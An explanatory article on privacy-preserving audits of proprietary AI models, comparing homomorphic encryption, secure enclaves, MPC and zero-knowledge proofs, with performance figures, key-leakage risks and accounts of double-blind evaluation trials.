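Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, ran a small neural network on encrypted images of handwritten digits, and it classified 99% of them correctly. The network was shallow enough to need no bootstrapping, and its nonlinear step squared each number. A run took about 250 seconds on a PC, whether it processed one image or 4,096.

Progress on language models is much more recent. In 2025, THOR took about ten minutes on one A100 GPU to run BERT-Base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters that classifies text but does not write it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut that to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU, and to 8.1 seconds on eight RTX 5090 gaming cards.

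| Measured by | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2016 | Small digit-reading network | One PC | Up to 4,096 images | About 250 s |
| Yu and colleagues, February 2026 | Llama 3 8B | One A100 | Write one token | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | Read a 128-token prompt | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | BERT-Base | Eight RTX 5090s | Process one text | 8.1 s |
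| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3 8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | Read a 128-token prompt | 21.6 s |
| Belfort, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | Write one token | 0.6 s |

Reading a prompt and writing a token are different tasks, so the rows are not all directly comparable. Yu and colleagues also got their figure by adding up the times of separate modules. The closest comparison is between Themis and TurboFHE, which takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 to read a prompt of the same length.

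Even that comparison assumes equally strong encryption. HomomorphicEncryption.org, a group of researchers from companies, universities and governments, published a security standard in 2018 limiting how large a scheme's numbers may be. CKKS does its arithmetic modulo a very large number, called the modulus. A larger modulus allows more multiplications between bootstraps, but it makes the encryption easier to break unless the polynomials are also longer. Yu and colleagues use a modulus of 1,763 bits, which they say gives 128-bit security under the standard, meaning an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. TurboFHE's bootstrapping benchmark uses a modulus just below that size. Themis uses polynomials of the same length, but its stated settings add up to a modulus of roughly 2,200 bits, so it appears to fall short of 128-bit security. A more secure version of Themis would have to bootstrap more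 often or use longer polynomials, and would probably take longer than 366 seconds.

The standard covers security parameters rather than the details of each scheme. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a series on fully homomorphic encryption (28033), with separate parts for the main families of schemes. An auditor cannot learn from either effort whether an encrypted model still gives the same answers as the original.

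Bel-0 comes closest to what an audit needs, because it writes whole answers. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), the launch post from its developer, Belfort, reports that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. All the performance figures for Bel-0 are Belfort's own. Belfort also reports that Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model for 0.028% of about 304,000 tokens. At that rate, roughly one 385-token answer in ten would contain a different choice, which could change everything after it. These differences should barely affect an overall failure rate, but they could matter in a dispute over one answer.

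According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, the preview handles one request at a time, and each request can have at most 513 tokens, including up to 128 for the prompt. The server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for each secret key, which would take an hour to upload at 100 megabits a second. To avoid storing a separate set for each user, Belfort gave all users of the preview the same secret key and published the seed that generates it, so anyone who intercepts a preview ciphertext can decrypt it. The launch post's claim that only the user holds the key is not true of the preview, though Belfort reports that some testers have used their own keys.

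### An audit at Bel-0's speed

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 questions and wants a 385-token answer to each, the longest that Bel-0 can generate from a 128-token prompt. At 1.7 tokens a second, generating all 385,000 tokens would take about 63 hours.

A model with a trillion parameters is 125 times as large as one with 8 billion. If running time grew in proportion to size, the same audit would take about 330 days on the same machines. Those machines also could not hold the model if the company stored its weights in encoded form, because the storage needed would grow from hundreds of gigabytes to tens of terabytes.

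The computation needed may grow more slowly than the number of weights in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Doubling a layer's width quadruples its weights but only doubles the list of numbers that needs bootstrapping, and the longer list may still fit in one ciphertext. But the matrix products do grow with the weights, so they would eventually take up most of the running time in a very large model.

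Many of the largest models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them. A trillion-parameter model might use 32 billion parameters per token, so it needs only about four times as much computation as Llama 3 8B. Encryption removes this saving because the router's choice is a ciphertext, and the server cannot skip experts without knowing which ones were chosen. It has to run them all and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted zero, just as an encrypted program has to compute both branches of an "if". The company could arrange to learn the router's choices, but they depend on the auditor's words and would leak something about the questions. For these models, the factor of 125 between Llama 3 8B and a trillion-parameter model is a reasonable guess, and the slowdown relative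 to normal use is about 30 times worse than for a dense model.

Reasoning models would take even longer to audit, because they write long chains of thought before they answer. At 10,000 tokens per question, the audit would take 26 times as long, or about 23 years for the trillion-parameter model on Bel-0's eight GPUs. Memory would also run short, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Yu and colleagues found that these take about 17 GB under encryption for 1,024 tokens of Llama 3 8B, so 10,000 tokens would take about 166 GB.

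Using more machines can make an audit much faster, because its questions do not depend on one another. A company with a hundred copies of the setup could give each copy ten questions and finish the 330-day audit in a little over three days. Extra machines speed up a single answer much less. In tests by You and colleagues, eight GPUs processed a Llama prompt less than four times as fast as one, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones and the GPUs have to exchange data.

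The price might also be tolerable, and for short answers it looks like a smaller obstacle than the engineering. Belfort estimates that if several users shared one B200 GPU, a dollar could buy 2,800 tokens. At that price, the small model's audit would cost about $140, and the trillion-parameter version about $17,000, or $450,000 with long reasoning. However, Bel-0 cannot yet share a GPU in this way, and nobody has shown that such a system works at a trillion parameters.

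### What could close the gap

Most of the recent gains have come from software, much of which specialists had to write by hand. HEIR, the Google compiler that Kun works on, automates part of that work. By September 2026, its published examples included four small pre-trained models. TurboFHE automates another part, dividing the computation among GPUs. It takes about three minutes to find a good plan for running Llama on eight GPUs.

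Specialized chips for homomorphic encryption have taken longer than their supporters hoped. Zama's *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM* reported that several companies were aiming for a 1,000-fold speed-up from a first generation of chips planned for 2025, and up to 10,000-fold from a second. It forecast encrypted AI within five years. An encrypted chatbot has since been built, but it runs on ordinary GPUs.

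DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called DPRIVE in 2021 to design such chips, with teams led by Duality, Galois, Intel and SRI. Intel demonstrated its chip, Heracles, in February 2026 and reported that it ran up to about 5,000 times faster than one of Intel's own server processors. GPUs already provide much of that speed-up. When Yu and colleagues moved their system from a server processor to a GPU, it ran 158 times faster. A chip like Heracles might therefore be tens of times faster than a GPU, though this is a crude estimate because the figures come from different tests. A gain of that size on a whole language model would cut the 330-day audit to a couple of weeks on a single machine.

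Belfort plans its own hardware, which it hopes will by 2029 make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. Before that, it wants to build models of 27 and 70 billion parameters. Faisal reports that the 27-billion model, due in 2027, will have fewer and wider layers to suit encrypted computation. This design makes sense because layers have to run one after another and each needs its own bootstraps, while a ciphertext has room for a wider list. The design doesn't help an auditor much, because an audit has to test the model the company sells, which nobody designed for encryption.

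### What people already use

Several large companies use homomorphic encryption in consumer products, but for much smaller jobs. Apple's Live Caller ID Lookup for iPhones lets an app's server look up information about an incoming number without learning the number. Password Monitor in Microsoft's Edge browser checks saved passwords against a database of leaked ones without showing Microsoft the passwords. Both are lookups, which run the same short calculation whatever the user's data.

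Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, which recognises landmarks in photos, runs its neural network unencrypted on the phone. The network turns part of the photo into a short list of numbers, which the phone encrypts and sends to Apple's server. The server multiplies the encrypted list by the stored lists for known landmarks to get an encrypted similarity score for each, and the phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match. The server does only one round of multiplication and addition, so it does not need the long chain of layers and bootstraps that makes Llama slow.

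## Audits in which neither side reveals its secrets

Apple and Microsoft use homomorphic encryption to protect their customers' data, but in an audit of a private model, both sides have something to protect. The audit has mutual secrecy if the auditor does not obtain the model and the developer does not obtain the auditor's tests.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict in terms of sets. Each side has a set of information it wants to keep private and a set it needs from the other. A privacy problem arises when one side needs information the other wants to keep private, and the problem is mutual when this happens in both directions.

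Developers guard their weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and often their architecture and training methods too. Auditors guard their test questions because a developer that trains on them, even by accident, makes them useless. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. Auditors may also want to hide how they score the answers. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the emission controls properly only during it. Bucknall and colleagues suspect this would have been much harder if Volkswagen had known the procedure in less detail.

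*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. Some companies promise not to keep the questions that auditors send through their ordinary interfaces, but the auditors cannot check this. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

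A developer that doesn't know how auditors are working is less able to help them. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give auditors more information about the model, and that independence may be worth some duplicated effort. But neither point helps a developer that wants to check whether the auditor is staying within agreed limits.

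### Encrypting the questions

The simplest homomorphic design encrypts only the auditor's questions. The company runs its unencrypted model on them and returns answers that only the auditor can decrypt.

The company learns roughly how many questions the auditor asks, but not what they are or how the model answered. The auditor cannot tell which model produced the answers, so the company could substitute a more cautious one. Volkswagen needed software to detect emissions tests, but an AI developer usually knows when it is being tested, and knows for certain if only auditors send encrypted questions.

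The company's misuse filters cannot read the questions either. The company could run a filter under encryption, but the result would also be encrypted, so the company could not use it to raise an alarm or suspend the account. At most, it could multiply the answer by the encrypted result, so that a forbidden answer decrypts to zeros. That might suit an auditor testing the whole product. An auditor who wants to know the worst the model can do needs access to it without safeguards, and the company would then be offering an unfiltered model to someone whose questions it cannot see.

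The answers can also reveal something about the weights. Auditors want the model's probabilities for each possible next token, which give precise results with fewer runs, but Carlini and colleagues showed that such outputs can reveal the width of a commercial model's layers. The returned ciphertexts may leak more unless the scheme has circuit privacy.

### Encrypting the weights

The company could instead encrypt its weights, as Trask did in his 2017 tutorial, and let the auditor run the model.

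1. The company encrypts the weights under its own key and sends them to the auditor with the evaluation keys.
2. The auditor runs the encrypted model on readable questions, using its own machines.
3. The answers come out encrypted under the company's key, so the auditor asks the company to decrypt them.

The company does not see the auditor's questions. It cannot switch models halfway through the audit, although it could send an unusually cautious one at the start. The auditor learns the model's architecture, because it has to know which operations to run.

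The auditor needs the company to decrypt the answers, which puts both sides' secrets at risk. If the auditor sends the encrypted answers unchanged, the company can read them and guess the questions. The auditor can hide an answer by adding a random number to it under encryption, having the company decrypt the sum, and then subtracting the number. But then the company can't tell what it is decrypting, so the auditor, which also has the encrypted weights, could disguise those in the same way and get the company to decrypt them batch by batch.

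To prevent this, the company could decrypt only a single failure rate, which the auditor would calculate under encryption. The company would still have to trust that the number was a failure rate, and the auditor would have to trust the company to report it honestly.

### Encrypting both and splitting the key

Splitting the key means that neither side can decrypt anything alone.

1. The company and the auditor jointly create a public key, and each keeps a share of the matching secret key.
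2. The company encrypts its weights, and the auditor encrypts its questions and marking scheme.
3. One of them, or a third party, runs the model and marks the answers under encryption.
4. Both use their shares to decrypt the failure rate and nothing else.

Both sides learn the failure rate, and whoever runs the model also learns its architecture.

*FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post by a self-described beginner in FHE with a background in AI evaluation, proposes a lighter scheme. In its basic version, the auditor encrypts the test set and the evaluation runs in public. In a second version, the two sides split the key. The company supplies the model's encrypted outputs, a small program calculates the accuracy under encryption, and the two sides decrypt only that number. This also hides from the auditor which questions the model got wrong. A regulator would vouch for the test set,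 since the company cannot inspect it. The post calls the split-key version "not practicable" because each test set needs its own marking program, each model needs a new key, and the auditor must re-encrypt the questions every time.

Marking under encryption is fairly easy for multiple-choice questions. In the medical audit, however, someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous, and doing that under encryption would probably require running a second language model. Nobody could look at a strange answer to see whether the question was badly worded. The company could still encrypt a more cautious model than the one it sells.

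### How a decrypted result can expose the key

In all three designs someone decrypts a result, and with CKKS this can endanger the secret key, as Li and Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). In simplified form, a ciphertext consists of a list a and a total

b = a·s + m + e,

where s is the secret key, m the message and e the noise. Decryption returns m + e.

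Suppose the key s is (3, 5), a is (2, 7), the message is 100 and the noise is 1. Then b is (2 × 3 + 7 × 5) + 100 + 1 = 142, and the auditor decrypts it to 101. If the auditor publishes 101, the company can subtract it from 142 and learn that 2s₁ + 7s₂ = 41. A second result might show that 4s₁ + s₂ = 17, and the company could then solve the two equations for the key. If the auditor instead rounds 101 to 100 before publishing, the company gets 42, which is off by an amount it doesn't know. Li and Micciancio recovered full-sized keys from real software in seconds.

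An auditor who encrypts only the questions can safely publish a failure rate if the company ran the computation honestly, because the auditor counts the failures after decryption and the count contains no noise. Quoting the chatbot's words should also be fairly safe if the system chooses tokens under encryption, because the auditor rounds each decrypted value to a whole token number. Publishing raw probabilities would be dangerous. The risk is greater when the company encrypts its weights, because the auditor holds those ciphertexts and any unrounded result from the company could help the auditor recover the key.

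The usual remedy is to add fresh noise before releasing a result, but this makes the result less precise. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) explains that the amount of noise has to balance security against usefulness. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered keys from OpenFHE despite the added noise when the amount was based on the average case rather than the worst case. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), the protection can also fail if the server runs a different computation from the one the key holder chose the settings for. An auditor who does not know the company's model would find it hard to rule this out.

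Splitting the key does not remove the problem. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes a system for several parties to fine-tune a model without sharing their data. Each party adds noise to its part of the decryption, but only eight times as much as a new ciphertext contains. The proper amount is several orders of magnitude larger. Someone who could get similar results decrypted many times could average out the noise.

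Exact schemes such as BFV do not leak noise in this way, but a dishonest server can still attack them. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) showed how to recover a BFV key from one tampered ciphertext if the attacker sees its decryption. Even one bit of information about a decrypted result can reveal one bit of the key. An auditor who tells a dishonest company that an answer decrypted to gibberish might therefore help it recover the auditor's key.

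### The audits that OpenMined helped run

OpenMined has helped run several audits and trials of private systems, using tools other than homomorphic encryption. Its main tool is PySyft, an open-source library. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the basic procedure. The owner puts its data or model on a server, along with a mock version that has the same format but made-up contents. The auditor writes and submits code that works on the mock version. The owner reads the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real version and releases the result. The auditor can therefore ask questions that no ready-made interface supports, but the owner sees every question and can refuse it.

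The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, tried this method with the video platform Dailymotion in 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that researchers tested whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm disproportionately amplified highly suggestive videos, and found that it did not. The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion ran it on records of how strongly the algorithm recommended each video. The researchers never saw the records, so the study did not need an extensive legal review. But they kept nothing secret from Dailymotion, and they could not use this setup to confirm that the records were complete.

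In 2024, Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined tested a way to protect both sides' secrets in an audit. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the company and the institute sent their material to a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud that used an Nvidia H100 GPU. They used public stand-ins for their secrets, with GPT-2, from 2019, as the model and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio as the test. Both sides could read all the code, so with real secrets Anthropic would have seen the institute's method and the institute would have seen the model's architecture.

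Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The test showed that two organisations could jointly control a computation, but neither had risked anything valuable.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried such audits on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. One evaluator was AVERI, an auditing non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI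 Safety Institute ran its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. One party rents an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides compare this with the fingerprint they expect.
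3. The developer uploads its weights and the evaluator uploads its prompts, each with the code needed to run them. They can black out secret parts of the code if the software confirms that those parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. The enclave then runs it and releases the results to the agreed recipients.

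AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers to their own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google did not see either evaluator's prompts or the responses, and that neither evaluator saw the weights. The technical report gives no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure rather than about Gemini's safety.

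The protection was also weaker than under the full procedure. Gemini's software used proprietary components that the team could not replace in time. AVERI went ahead knowing that it therefore could not inspect all the code or have it checked against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

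An enclave is meant to keep secrets from the cloud operator as long as the operator and the chip maker do not collude. In this audit, Google was both the operator and the company under audit. The enclave protected the evaluators much better than a promise not to keep logs would have, but they still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

The trial used one GPU, but larger models would need clusters. Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. OpenMined is also working on confidential evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under an agreement announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

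### Choosing and combining techniques

If both sides could agree on a trusted third party, it could run the audit without special technology. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, compares this with using an enclave, which can hide the model's weights and architecture from the benchmark's owner. The main technical options differ in what people must trust.

| | Homomorphic encryption | Secure enclave | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
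|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom one must trust | Nobody, to keep the inputs secret from the server | The chip maker and the software inside | The parties, not to pool their shares | Nobody, to establish that the proved statement is true |
| Proof of correct computation | None by itself | A signed fingerprint of the software | Only in versions built to catch cheating | Yes |
| Overhead | Over 600 times the GPU time for Bel-0's small chatbot | Under 5% | Many messages; threefold in Terrisse's toy test, without network delays | Heavy for the developer, light for the auditor |
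| Access to the model | Usually questions and answers | Whatever both sides approve | Whatever both sides approve | Properties chosen in advance |
| Known weaknesses | Decrypted results can expose the key | Hardware leaks and software flaws | Collusion | The proof may cover a model that customers never use |

Trask, Messing and colleagues cite Nvidia's 2023 measurements for the 5% figure for enclaves and do not report a separate measurement from the Gemini trial. Even if the true figure were several times higher, enclaves would still add far less overhead than homomorphic encryption.

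Enclaves have a longer record of practical attacks. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves by observing side effects of the computation or by causing hardware faults. The software can fail too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded settings after taking the software's fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have changed the system's behavior without changing the fingerprint, a risk that homomorphic encryption avoids.

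Enclaves can also give auditors deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, which covers only questions and answers, from grey-box access to some internal values and white-box access to the weights, architecture and training data. A company could return encrypted internal values to an auditor, but the decrypted values might help the auditor reconstruct the model. Inside an enclave, the auditor's code could examine these values and release only a summary, though the Gemini trial did not test this.

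Zero-knowledge proofs can help guard against a developer switching models. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a developer can prove that some secret weights turn a public input into a given output, without revealing the weights. If the developer has already published a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, it can also prove that it used those weights. Checking the proof may take only milliseconds, though producing it takes far more work. One such system, ZKAudit, works on an image classifier and a recommendation model, both much smaller than a modern chatbot. It also assumes that the developer can see the whole audit, so it does not keep the auditor's questions secret.

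Combining such a proof with homomorphic encryption would protect the questions and show which weights produced the answers, but the developer would have to run both computations. An enclave can provide similar evidence with less computation, if the auditor trusts the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses enclaves for safety benchmarks. The same method could show customers that they are using the audited model. Microsoft's confidential AI service already publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

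Homomorphic encryption could handle a smaller part of the audit. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) uses CKKS to let a remote service run safety checks on AI agents without reading the data it receives. The scoring models are small enough to run on one thread of an ordinary processor, and their decisions matched those of the unencrypted versions in all 760 comparisons. Several companies could also test their chatbots in enclaves, encrypt their failure rates, and have a server calculate the industry average without decrypting any company's result.
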